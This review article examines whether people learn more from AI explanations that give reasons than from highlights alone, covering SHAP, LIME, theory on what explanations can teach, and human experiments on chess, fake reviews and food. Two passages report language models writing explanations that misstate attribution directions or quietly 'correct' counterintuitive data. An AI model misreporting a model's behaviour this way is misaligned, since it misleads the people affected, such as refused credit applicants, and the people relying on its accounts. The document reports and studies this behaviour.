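# Do people learn better from explanations that give reasons, or from highlights alone? Evidence from human-AI decision studies

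## What highlights and reasons are, and how learning from them is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people how a machine-learning model arrives at its predictions. Its explanations are often highlights, which mark the parts of an input that counted most in a prediction. Some also give a reason, which states why the marked part bears on the answer. Researchers have built many tools that produce one or the other, but it takes experiments with people to find out whether they learn more from a reason than from a highlight alone.

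Suppose a buyer writes, "Fitted it in ten minutes and have had no problems," and a model predicts that the review is positive. One interface only highlights the word "problems" as strong evidence for that prediction. Another highlights the same word and adds that satisfied buyers often write "no problems". In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) found this association between "problems" and positive reviews in classifiers they trained on Amazon reviews. "Problems" is an unintuitive feature, one that predicts an outcome in the data although common sense suggests the opposite or no link. A reader who sees only the highlighted word may well conclude that the model is broken.

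### From numbers to highlights

A highlight often starts as a feature attribution, a number for each feature (a word, an image region, a field in a table) that gives how far the feature pushed the prediction up or down. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, has a small example about the price of a flat. The model's average prediction over all flats is €310,000, which serves as the base value. For one particular flat, a nearby park adds €30,000, the floor area of 50 square metres adds €10,000, the second-floor location adds nothing and a ban on cats takes off €50,000. Base value plus contributions gives the prediction:

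310,000 + 30,000 + 10,000 + 0 − 50,000 = 300,000

To turn this into a highlight, an interface sorts the contributions by size and marks the largest. If it marks two, the reader sees the cat ban and the park but not the floor area, and sees the amounts only if the designer prints them. The sum doesn't explain why a cat ban would lower a price. Pet owners may bid less, or buildings that ban cats may have some other drawback that the data do not record.

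Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the general form. An additive feature attribution is a simple stand-in for the model,

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

where φ₀ is the base value, φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, M is the number of features and z′ᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. With every feature present, the total should equal the model's own output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

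LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for finding the contributions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which computes the weights of a simple linear model that imitates the original model near one input. LIME deletes words at random (or greys out patches of an image) and runs the original model on each altered copy. It then fits the linear model to the results, using at most a fixed number of features and giving more importance to the copies closest to the original input. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

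SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own method, computes how much the expected prediction changes when a feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that accounts for word combinations predicts a 0.50 chance of a positive review before any words are known, 0.45 given "no" alone, 0.55 given "problems" alone, and 0.90 given both. If "no" comes first, it contributes −0.05 and "problems" then contributes +0.45. If "problems" comes first, it contributes +0.05 and "no" then contributes +0.35. The averages are +0.15 for "no" and +0.25 for "problems", which add to the initial 0.50 to give the full prediction of 0.90. These separate averages don't show that the two words work as a pair, which is what a reader would most like to know.

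Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions, the SHAP values, satisfies local accuracy and two other reasonable conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of methods like SHAP, points out that the proof assumes a rule for what the model predicts when some features are missing, and that the choice of rule affects the result. A claim that a word "counted most" therefore depends on this convention.

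### The two claims in a reason

Someone might explain that the word "problems" counts towards a positive prediction because satisfied buyers write "no problems". This explanation includes a claim about the model, that it used the word and that the word pushed the prediction up. It also includes a claim about the world, that the word is associated with positive reviews because of how buyers write. A highlight conveys only the claim about the model.

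The gap is clear in the classifiers of Qu and colleagues, which weight each word separately and so don't use the phrase "no problems" in their calculations. The reason is a true statement about the reviews the classifier was trained on, and a person could use it to judge reviews without AI.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, built this separation into a way of scoring written explanations. In one example, a model predicts whether a player on a given team will win a football match's best-player award. According to the explanation, the team's many fouls lowered its chances because people do not appreciate aggressive play. The claim about fouls can be checked against the SHAP table to see whether the feature has the stated rank, direction and value. The paper calls the claim about aggressive play an "assumption", and no SHAP table can confirm it, because it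 is general knowledge about football that the writer added.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A highlight on "Posting" would correctly show what the model relied on, but anyone who took it as a lesson about atheism would learn something false.

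A reason can also fail in the opposite way, by fitting what is generally true of the world but misreporting the model. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP values into letters for people whom a model had refused credit, promotion or a place at law school, or had assigned to remedial classes. In the German credit data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, which is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods. Across all four datasets, the share of features whose direction was described correctly ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 86% of the direction errors presented a favourable feature as a ground for refusal.

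Papers on language processing often call highlights "rationales", which is misleading because a highlight contains no rationale in the ordinary sense. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations written or marked by people and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) instead classifies explanations by content. It treats a highlighted passage as evidence and a statement of how the evidence leads to the answer as a "proximal mechanism", and holds that evidence alone does not explain the answer. Some free-text explanations in the datasets don't explain it either, because they merely repeat the conclusion. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how people attribute an intention to whatever chose the highlighted words,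 so a highlight can be accurate about the model and still give them the wrong idea.

Who writes the reasons differs from study to study. In some, subject experts write them. These experts can vouch for the claim about the world but often can't see the model's calculation. In others, the researchers write a template or a set of rules and fill in the details for each case. Since about 2023, language models have increasingly written the reasons, usually from a table of attributions. Any of these writers can get the claim about the model wrong. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wrote 60 explanations themselves, and an automatic check flagged eight for errors of rank or direction. Seven of the eight did contain a mistake or an ambiguity.

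They also gave language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tables in which they had reversed every direction, so that scoring goals appeared to hurt a team's chances. Depending on the language model, roughly 15% to 31% of the directions were switched back to the sensible ones, contradicting the table. If the reasons in a learning experiment replace whatever looks odd about the model being explained with something sensible, participants will find them easy to follow but will form a false picture of that model. The harm will be greatest for unintuitive features, where readers most need help.

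### Four outcomes that studies run together

A claim that an explanation "helps people understand" can refer to any of four measurements. In the case of product reviews they look like this:

| Outcome | What participants do | Is the AI's help present? |
|---|---|---|
| Task learning | Judge new reviews by themselves, and do better than before | No |
| Model understanding | Predict what the model will output for a new review (forward simulation), or name the words that drive its output | The model is the subject of the test |
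| Accuracy while assisted | Judge reviews with the model's prediction on screen | Yes |
| Satisfaction or trust | Rate how clear, helpful or trustworthy the system seems | Usually |

A person can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone who has noticed that the newsgroup classifier reacts to "Posting" will be good at forward simulation but no better at telling whether a writer is an atheist. A person who copies every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% while assisted and may learn nothing. Average accuracy can also hide overreliance, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, because a good AI is seldom wrong.

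Ratings of the text itself are even further from measuring learning. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on five tasks about forecasts of household electricity use. Explanations of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility, but these improved accuracy on none of the tasks. Language models stood in for human readers, so the result casts doubt on quality scores but provides almost no evidence about people. Test names can also mislead, since the paper calls one task forward simulation even though the judge estimates the size of the model's error rather than predicting its output.

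### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

Forward simulation is easy to run, and researchers have often used it as a proxy task, a substitute for watching people make real decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether this substitution works. They showed people 24 photographs of plates of food, each with the yes-or-no question of whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. The researchers used a scripted AI instead of a real model. It was right on 75% of the plates and had two styles of explanation. One style showed four other plates that the AI supposedly considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised.

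In the first online experiment, with 183 people in the final analysis, participants saw the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either style. They trusted the AI that showed example plates slightly more (3.55 versus 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% said they would prefer that AI for assessing the fat content of food.

A second online experiment, with 102 people, used the same plates but asked participants for their own decision. This time the preference reversed, with 63% preferring the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusting it more. When the AI was right, participants' accuracy was similar with both styles (78% with examples and 81% with ingredients, not a significant difference). When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with examples but only 48% of the time with ingredients. Because the question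 was yes-or-no, every wrong answer on those plates agreed with the AI, so the rates of overreliance were 37% and 52%. Participants thus followed the AI's mistakes more often with the style that most of them preferred. This difference barely showed in overall accuracy because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when they are deciding about food, they can glance at it and accept the recommendation. A small in-person study fits this account. Eleven people made the same food decisions while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, and eight preferred the example plates, as in the prediction experiment. One participant said of the ingredient lists that "you can see what it's detecting but not why", but still found them more trustworthy.

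The effort account is plausible but not proven, because the two online experiments differed in another way. Participants saw the true fat content in the first but not in the second, which could by itself change which AI looks trustworthy. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and found the same pattern, which supports the main results. Those results show that rating an AI highly or predicting its answers well does not guarantee making good decisions with it.

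The study is only indirect evidence for the comparison of highlights with reasons. An ingredient list resembles a highlight, since it names what the AI picked out and leaves the reader to work out how the ingredients relate to fat, but a set of similar plates is not a reason. The study also did not measure task learning, because it did not test whether participants judged plates of food better without the AI after using it. Participants who saw explanations answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's recommendations and 46% for those who had no AI. Copying the AI every time would have given a score of 75%.

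## What theory predicts each kind of explanation can teach

A highlight gives people information about the model, while a reason can also give them information about the world. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, proved what people can and cannot learn from an explanation that comes from the model alone. They begin with three things that a person may come to understand:

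- the task, a rule f that gives the true answer f(X) for every input X
- the model, a rule g that gives the prediction g(X)
- the model's errors, which are the inputs where f(X) ≠ g(X)

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that tested explanations on people, and every study measured at least one of these. If the question is yes-or-no and people can see the prediction, spotting an error is the same as knowing the answer, because a wrong "yes" means the answer is "no".

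### What an explanation from the model alone can teach

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. Chen and colleagues draw arrows from the input and the model to the prediction, and from the model to the explanation, because methods such as LIME and SHAP produce explanations by running the model. No arrow runs from the true answer to the explanation. People's beliefs about the task, the model and its errors depend on their intuitions, by which Chen and colleagues mean what people already know or assume about the task, correctly or not.

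Theorem 1 covers people who can't see the model's prediction. Without an explanation, they can only use the input to guess what it will be. An explanation gives them information about the model, so it can improve their guesses even if they know nothing about the task.

Theorem 2 covers people who can see the prediction. It holds that an explanation made from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors beyond what the prediction already gives them, unless they have useful intuitions. The proof reads this off the diagram. Once the input X and the model g are fixed, the explanation E carries no further information about the true answer Y:

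E ⟂ Y | X, g

A person with no intuitions can therefore do no better than copy the AI's prediction, so the person and the AI together can't outperform the AI alone.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. A highlight on "basketball" can teach the alien that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but not what sport is or when the model has misfiled an article.

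People who do have intuitions can use them to check a highlight. They may think that the model has used an irrelevant feature, such as the word "Chicago" in deciding whether a hotel review is fake, or that it has used a relevant feature in the wrong direction, for example by predicting that a defendant will reoffend because he is well educated. Either judgement can expose an error, but only if the intuition is sound. In the dataset behind the hotel example, "Chicago" is a relevant feature, though an unintuitive one. Paid online workers wrote the fake reviews, all about Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. Someone who rejects predictions because they rely on "Chicago" will therefore reject good ones.

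One limit of Theorem 2 is that it concerns a single case with the prediction on screen, whereas task learning builds up over many cases and is measured after the AI is removed. In an appendix on learning over time, Chen and colleagues conclude that people without useful intuitions can still improve, but that the model limits how much. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who learns to imitate it perfectly will also be right 90% of the time without it. Highlights could make the model easier to imitate, so they can teach the task to the extent that the model is right, but they will also teach its mistakes.

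The other limit is the assumption that the prediction on screen is the best the model can offer. An interface that shows only "positive" hides whether the model's probability was 51% or 99%. SHAP contributions add up to the model's output, so a reader who saw all of them could work out that probability and be wary of close calls, even without knowing anything about the task. Plain highlights would not allow this, because they mark words without giving amounts.

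### An experiment on intuitions

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each of eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. They saw each person's age and education, together with an AI's prediction and a highlight on the feature it had supposedly used. The researchers chose the predictions and highlights themselves, without using a real model. For 106 participants, they replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B", which put these participants in roughly the alien's position.

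The most informative result comes from 70 participants who saw the real names and who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with predictions like "a 24-year-old with a master's degree earns more than $50,000" 91% of the time when education was highlighted and 84% of the time when age was. Since the predictions were the same, the seven-point difference must come from the highlight. When the prediction went against their beliefs, agreement fell to between 22% and 25%, but this is weak evidence about highlights because these participants would probably have disagreed without one.

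The comparison with the anonymous features is less reliable. According to the main text, participants who saw only "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names. The theory predicts this, since people without intuitions have no basis for disagreeing with the AI. But in an appendix table, agreement in the anonymous group was between 39% and 49% for each of the eight kinds of profile and averaged 45%, which would reverse the result. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The experiment also measured agreement rather than accuracy or learning, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly support their theorems.

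### What a reason adds, and what it can hide

Theorem 2 does not apply to reasons, because the person writing a reason can add knowledge that did not come from the model. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that designers build information about the task and errors into explanations. For example, an interface could state that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature.

Reasons can draw on outside knowledge, but Theorem 1 holds only for explanations that come from the model. It does not cover a reason whose writer has never examined the model.

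Learning the task can differ from learning about the model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain the word "problems". Of these, 700 are positive, and 650 of the positive ones say "no problems". None of the 300 negative reviews contains that phrase. A model that only counts words treats "problems" as positive wherever it occurs. Two people who are just learning English study some of the model's predictions. One sees only a highlight on "problems", as evidence for a positive review. The other is given the reason that satisfied buyers write "no problems".

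Both now read a new review containing the words "problems since the first week". The person who had the highlight correctly expects the word to push the model towards "positive", but may also conclude that the buyer is satisfied. The person who had the reason sees that the "no" is missing and correctly judges the review negative, but may expect the model to detect the missing "no" too, which it can't.

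If each of them turns the lesson into a rule and applies it to all 1,000 reviews, the scores are:

| What the person learned from | Reviews judged correctly | Reviews where the person correctly predicts the word's effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight ("problems" is positive) | 700 | 1,000 |
| Reason ("no problems" is positive, other uses are negative) | 950 | 650 |

The person who was given the reason misjudges only the 50 positive reviews that mention problems in some other way. But this person wrongly predicts the model's answer for all 350 reviews that lack the phrase "no problems".

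A fuller reason would avoid the trade-off: "The model counts 'problems' as positive everywhere, because most reviews with this word say 'no problems'." This sentence is longer, but it is correct about both the model and the world. So if reasons damage people's understanding of the model in an experiment, that may only be because those particular reasons didn't describe the model.

The illustration only works with beginners in English, because a fluent speaker would recognise the complaint at once. Chen and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the model emulates something people already do well, such as sorting articles by topic, from tasks in which people don't know the answers, such as predicting who will reoffend. People can learn little from reasons about a task they have already mastered, though reasons may still help them make sense of the model.

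### The purpose that readers see in a highlight

Theorem 1 describes what a highlight makes possible for a reader who draws only correct conclusions from it. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give reasons to doubt that people do this. They start from the premise that people explain behaviour by its purpose as well as its causes. For example, "She drank the water because she was thirsty" attributes a want to the drinker. People do the same with machines, so they see highlighted words as chosen for a purpose. Because the highlighting method doesn't supply a purpose, they have to guess one.

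Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways a reader is likely to interpret a highlight. The reader may take it as a summary, meaning that the AI first picked out the useful words and then decided from those alone. Or the reader may take it as evidence, meaning that the AI decided first and then marked some words in support, in which case the unmarked words may have been decisive.

The paper applies this to systems with two parts, a selector that marks some words and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had accepted such highlights as faithful because the predictor provably used nothing else. But developers often train both parts on the same task, so the selector can decide the answer itself. In a made-up example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The system wrongly classifies the review as negative because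 it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Its developers trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid marking such a word, so it marks "disappointed" instead. A reader would conclude that the model misunderstood "disappointed", even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights from real systems of this type could contain hidden information. They trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decision from the positions of the highlights alone. On news articles in four categories, it predicted one system's decisions correctly 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This shows that highlights can carry information that no reader would think to look for, though it doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions.

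Their remedy is to have the model decide on the full text before a selector marks any words. A check then confirms that the model gives the same answer from the marked words alone, so readers who take the highlight as evidence will be right. LIME and SHAP also mark words after the model has decided, but without this check, and a reader who takes their highlights as summaries will be wrong about the unmarked words. Even a highlight that passes the check doesn't explain why "problems" should count in favour of a product, and people often invent a reason.

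### The case for working out the reason oneself

The argument so far suggests that reasons should teach the task better than highlights, but research on learning supports a rival prediction that people learn more when they have to produce the explanation themselves. Psychologists call this self-explanation. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues reported that students who explained more to themselves while studying also learned more. That could have been because good students explain more, so in 1994 Chi and different colleagues ran an experiment with a text about blood circulation. Thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds who had to explain each line to themselves learned more than those who read each line twice, but they also spent nearly twice as long on the text.

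*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) combined 69 such comparisons, with 5,917 participants in all. On average, people prompted to explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on later tests than people in the comparison groups. The advantage was 0.67 over people who had received no additional explanation and 0.35 over people who had received a ready-made explanation from the instructor.

This last figure, 0.35, bears directly on the choice between highlights and reasons, because a reason is a ready-made explanation. If the advantage came only from the extra information in an explanation, it should make no difference who produced it. But the figure rests on only six studies, and Bisra mentions an earlier meta-analysis by Wittwer and Renkl, also of six studies, that found no difference. Extra study time may also account for part of the effect. The overall advantage was 0.41 in the five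 studies where both groups took equally long and 0.72 in the sixteen where self-explainers took longer, although that difference could be due to chance. Combining the methods may help. In a study by Cho and Jonassen that Bisra reviews, participants learned equally well from their own explanations and from ready-made ones, and learned most when they compared the two.

A highlight may also not lead to self-explanation at all. In nearly all of these studies, learners were asked to explain, and many learners don't do so unasked. A highlight doesn't include a prompt to explain. The food experiments of Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are busy deciding may only glance at what the AI shows them.

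Self-explanation can also do harm. Williams and Lombrozo argue in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* that explaining helps because it leads people to look for a pattern that unifies what they see. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder predicted that the same habit would cause trouble when the pattern has exceptions. They asked 240 people to learn which of ten fictional vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so participants could memorise the colours. Each description also included a clue, such as "drives on glaciers" or "made in Africa", that the vehicle was for a cold or hot climate. For half of the participants, climate always predicted the name, and for the others it failed for two vehicles in every round. Some participants explained each answer aloud, while others just said what they were thinking.

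When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained failed to get all ten vehicles right in the 15 rounds allowed, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When it had no exceptions, those who explained were slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 164 people, used patterns that linked age and personality to giving to charity. Explaining again increased errors only when the patterns had exceptions. The extra errors were mainly on the exceptions and persisted through five rounds of feedback.

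A highlight usually points to a pattern that has exceptions. In the invented review data, 700 of the 1,000 reviews containing "problems" are positive and 300 are not. A learner who explains the highlight to himself might decide that buyers mention problems once the seller has fixed them, and then apply this to every review with the word. Because many AI tools show only the prediction, he would also have less chance to discover his mistake than the participants in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, who saw the correct answer after every trial. The comparison is limited, though, because those experiments didn't involve AI and the researchers deliberately set up conditions in which explaining was likely to hinder learning.

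### Predictions that experiments can test

The two lines of argument predict opposite results for task learning. If the knowledge in a reason matters most, people who studied with reasons should do better on new cases without the AI than people who studied with highlights. The gap should be widest for unintuitive features and nearly vanish where people could easily supply the reason themselves. If the effort of explaining matters most, highlights should teach at least as well as reasons once the experimenter asks people to explain them. A fair test needs one group that only sees highlights, one that sees highlights and has to explain them, and one that receives reasons, all with the same study time.

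In forward simulation, highlights should help people who can't see the prediction. Adding a reason should help further only if it makes a correct claim about the model. A reason that is only about the world should mislead people on inputs like "problems since the first week", where the model's prediction differs from the common-sense one. An experiment that tests only typical inputs would miss this effect. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, telling people how the system chose the highlighted words should improve their predictions, even when the highlights stay the same.

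When the prediction is on screen, highlights should reduce overreliance only among people who know enough about the task to recognise a bad feature. Replacing the feature names with letters should remove this benefit. If people who explain highlights to themselves overgeneralise, they should make mistakes mostly on exceptions to the pattern. Their average accuracy could then stay the same or rise while they get worse at those exceptions.

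## Experiments on whether people get better at the task

*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) has the most direct comparison of task learning with and without reasons. Das and Chernova gave chess players different kinds of help in practice games over three days and measured how well the players did without it.

### Three days of chess

The help came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that plays better than most people. Das and Chernova assigned each player at random to one of four groups:

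| Group | Help during practice games |
|---|---|
| No help | None |
| Highlighted move | The best available move, marked in colour on the board |
| Engine reasons | The highlighted move, plus reasons taken from the engine's evaluation |
| Full reasons | The highlighted move, plus reasons that also draw on general knowledge of chess |

Stockfish evaluates a position by combining more than 100 weighted factors, such as how many legal moves a player has, how much danger the king is in and whether a pawn can safely advance to the far side of the board. A program selected the factors with the largest weights and turned them into sentences. For the full reasons, the researchers added three facts that the evaluation does not represent explicitly: whether the move captures a piece, gives check or leads to checkmate within two moves. If a player in either group that received reasons tried a move from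 the worst third of those available, the program displayed reasons against it.

The researchers recruited 68 people online who knew the rules of chess. They dropped eight who had missed a day or won every game, which left 60, or about 15 per group if the groups were equal. Everyone played White against Stockfish in endgames, defined as positions with at most 12 pieces. White could win each endgame in fewer than five moves, and players had ten. Each day they played three test games without help, three practice games with their group's help, and three more test games. A day's practice included about 18 recommended moves.

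Das and Chernova used two measures of playing strength. The win rate counts a tie, or running out of moves, as half a win. The move percentile compares each move with all the legal alternatives:

percentile = 100 × (k − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of legal moves and k is the rank of the chosen move, counting from the worst. With 21 legal moves, the third best has rank 19 and scores 90.

The groups' win rates did not differ significantly on the first day, but differences emerged on the second and third. Players given full reasons won significantly more often than both players shown highlighted moves and players given no help. Their moves were also significantly better than those of players given no help, but not significantly better than those of players shown highlighted moves. No other comparison between groups was significant on either measure, including the one between highlighted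 moves and no help.

The extra facts may explain why win rate improved when move quality did not. Someone who learns to notice a checkmate two moves away has gained a real but narrow skill, and will win more endgames even if their other moves are no better than before.

It is harder to tell whether the full reasons worked because of their content or because there was more to read. They sometimes included an extra sentence about a coming checkmate, which made them longer than the engine reasons. Length alone probably doesn't account for the result, because players with engine reasons also had much more to read than players with a highlighted move, and they did not measurably benefit. But the full reasons did not significantly beat the engine reasons either, so the study cannot show that the added chess knowledge caused the improvement. Das and Chernova suspect that a longer study would have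 revealed a significant difference between the two. With about 15 players per group, only a large effect was likely to show up. Separating length from content would have required another group that read equally long text with nothing useful in it (a placebo explanation).

Highlights in explainable AI usually mark what counted in the evaluation, such as an exposed king, whereas this study highlighted the move to make. It therefore compared recommendations with and without reasons, and did not test what players would have learned from seeing the relevant pieces marked. Unlike the players shown highlighted moves, those given reasons were also warned about bad moves, and the warnings themselves may have taught them something.

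On all three days, players given full reasons rated their improvement higher than players given highlighted moves or no help did, even though win rates did not yet differ on the first day.

### Written rules against highlighted examples

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested highlights in the strict sense, and with many more people. The task was to spot fake reviews in a set of 800 genuine and 800 made-up Chicago hotel reviews, which Chen and colleagues also use as an example. A simple linear classifier judged 86% of held-out reviews correctly.

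Some participants trained on ten highlighted examples. They judged each review and then saw the right answer, the classifier's prediction and its ten most important words, coloured red if they counted towards "fake" and green if they counted towards "genuine". Other participants read a list of guidelines that the researchers had paraphrased from scientific papers on fake reviews. According to the guidelines, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, while genuine reviews describe the hotel more concretely, with words like "small" and "bathroom".

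The experiment had 480 participants in six groups of 80. Three groups saw highlighted examples, which the researchers chose either at random or with one of two algorithms that favour important words. One group read the guidelines, one read the guidelines and saw examples, and one had no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

After every kind of training, people judged about 60% of the reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50%. No kind of training differed significantly from another, and only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples were significantly better than no training. The results supported neither of Lai and colleagues' predictions, which were that examples would teach more than guidelines and that combining the two would teach most.

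This looks like a tie between reasons and highlights, but most of the guidelines gave no reason for the patterns they described. Those patterns were more general than single words, yet a reader told that fakes "tend to contain more verbs" learns no more about the cause than one who sees "stay" highlighted. No guideline mentioned "Chicago", the unintuitive sign of a fake. Lai and colleagues explain the word in the introduction to their paper, but their participants never saw that explanation. Their study did not test reasons on an unintuitive feature by showing the explanation to one group and withholding it from another.

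The highlighted examples also had an advantage, because they came with the right answers. People might have learned as much from ten labelled reviews without highlights, but no group was given those. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the guidelines and at least 100 seconds on the examples (10 seconds each), so they may have learned as much from the guidelines in far less time.

Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 graduate students do the task while thinking aloud. All eight who read guidelines remembered a couple of rules and applied them. Of the 12 who saw examples, seven relied on memorised words or simple matching. One of them recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were puzzled about why the words counted, made up reasons to help them remember, and thought they would have learned better if they had been given reasons.

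The main experiment gives that belief little support. Participants found the guidelines significantly more useful than the random examples but learned no more from them. As many as 90% found the combination useful, although it was not significantly better than no training. As in the chess study, people were poor judges of what had helped them learn.

Lai and colleagues suspected that people couldn't remember the patterns. In a second experiment, another 480 people all trained with guidelines and examples, and most then had some help on screen while they judged the new reviews. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Highlights in a single colour, which do not show which way a word counts, made no significant difference. Adding the AI's prediction and the option to reopen the guidelines to the red and green highlights brought no further significant gain.

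People earned these scores with help, so they are not evidence of task learning. They show that a highlight without a direction gives people very little useful information. In a third experiment, training on examples helped people even when highlights stayed on screen, and highlights from the simple classifier helped more than those from BERT, a more accurate neural network that classified 91% of the reviews correctly.

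### Getting people to use a reason

People learn from a reason only if they think about it, and they may see no need to think about it if they already have the answer. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, using reasons about food. Each question showed two meals and asked which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. The answer always depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat.

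The researchers wrote three questions for each of eight facts, 24 in total, and mixed the facts together in the question order. For each fact, participants answered one question to test what they already knew, one with some form of help, and one to test what they had learned. The simulated AI was always right, though the researchers told participants it was right "most of the time but not always". Its explanation stated only the relevant fact about the world.

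In the first experiment, with 251 people, participants saw the AI's recommendation and the reason for it before they chose. They made better decisions than without help. But judging by the later questions, they learned no more than when they were only told "Correct" or "Not quite" after answering. In the second, with 268 people, participants chose first, then saw the recommendation and the reason, and could change their answer. Gajos and Mamykina expected this to produce learning, but it did not.

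In the third experiment, 221 people saw the reason but no recommendation. This time they both made better decisions and learned, and a repetition with 300 people gave the same result. These results fit the self-explanation effect, since a participant who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to find the avocado and work out which meal it favours. A participant who also sees the recommendation can skip that step.

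Gajos and Mamykina drew the idea from research on navigation aids. In a study by Dey and colleagues, people using a map that showed their position found their way equally well with or without arrows for each turn, but those without arrows learned more about their surroundings.

The evidence is incomplete in two ways. Each experiment compared one form of AI help with the same two conditions without AI, so no experiment compared the three forms with each other. The researchers also inferred how hard people were thinking from how much they learned, instead of measuring it directly, so the effort account is a likely explanation that hasn't been observed.

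The chess players did learn, even though they were shown the recommended move. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who play chess tend to think hard about it anyway. The chess study also lasted three days and gave players many chances to use the same kind of reason, whereas participants in the food experiments got help with each fact only once.

None of these experiments used highlights. Highlighting the avocado without giving a recommendation would also leave people to draw their own conclusion. But the people with the most to learn, those who don't know that avocados are fatty, would have no basis for one.

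### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

Removing the recommendation is not always practical. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) kept it and changed the content of the explanation. An ordinary, one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice, whereas a contrastive explanation gives the reasons that choice is better than some alternative. If the alternative is what the person would have picked, the explanation directly addresses the point on which they are mistaken.

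The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. To find the likely mistake, the system uses two scoring rules of the same form:

f(x, y) = w · g(x, y)

Here g(x, y) is a list of numbers for how well exercise y suits person x in intensity, in goals (fitness of the heart and lungs, muscle, flexibility) and in preferences (indoors or outdoors, alone or in a group). The weights w set how much each of these matters. The researchers fitted one set of weights to the choices of an exercise scientist and another to the choices of laypeople who had no help. The system then works in four steps:

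1. It takes the AI's recommendation, a, which is normally the exercise with the highest score under the expert's weights.
2. It finds the exercise b that scores highest under the laypeople's weights, leaving out a. This is the most likely wrong answer.
3. It multiplies each number in g by the expert's weight for both exercises and subtracts the results for b from those for a. A positive difference favours the AI's choice, a negative one favours the likely human choice, and a zero drops out.
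4. GPT-4, a language model, turns the remaining differences into a short text.

One of the fictional people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system predicts that many people would choose resistance training for her, while the AI recommends pilates. According to the contrastive explanation, resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided explanation gives the merits of pilates for intensity, goals and preferences. The prediction comes from a model of the average layperson, so everyone sees the same "likely" mistake, including people who would not have made it.

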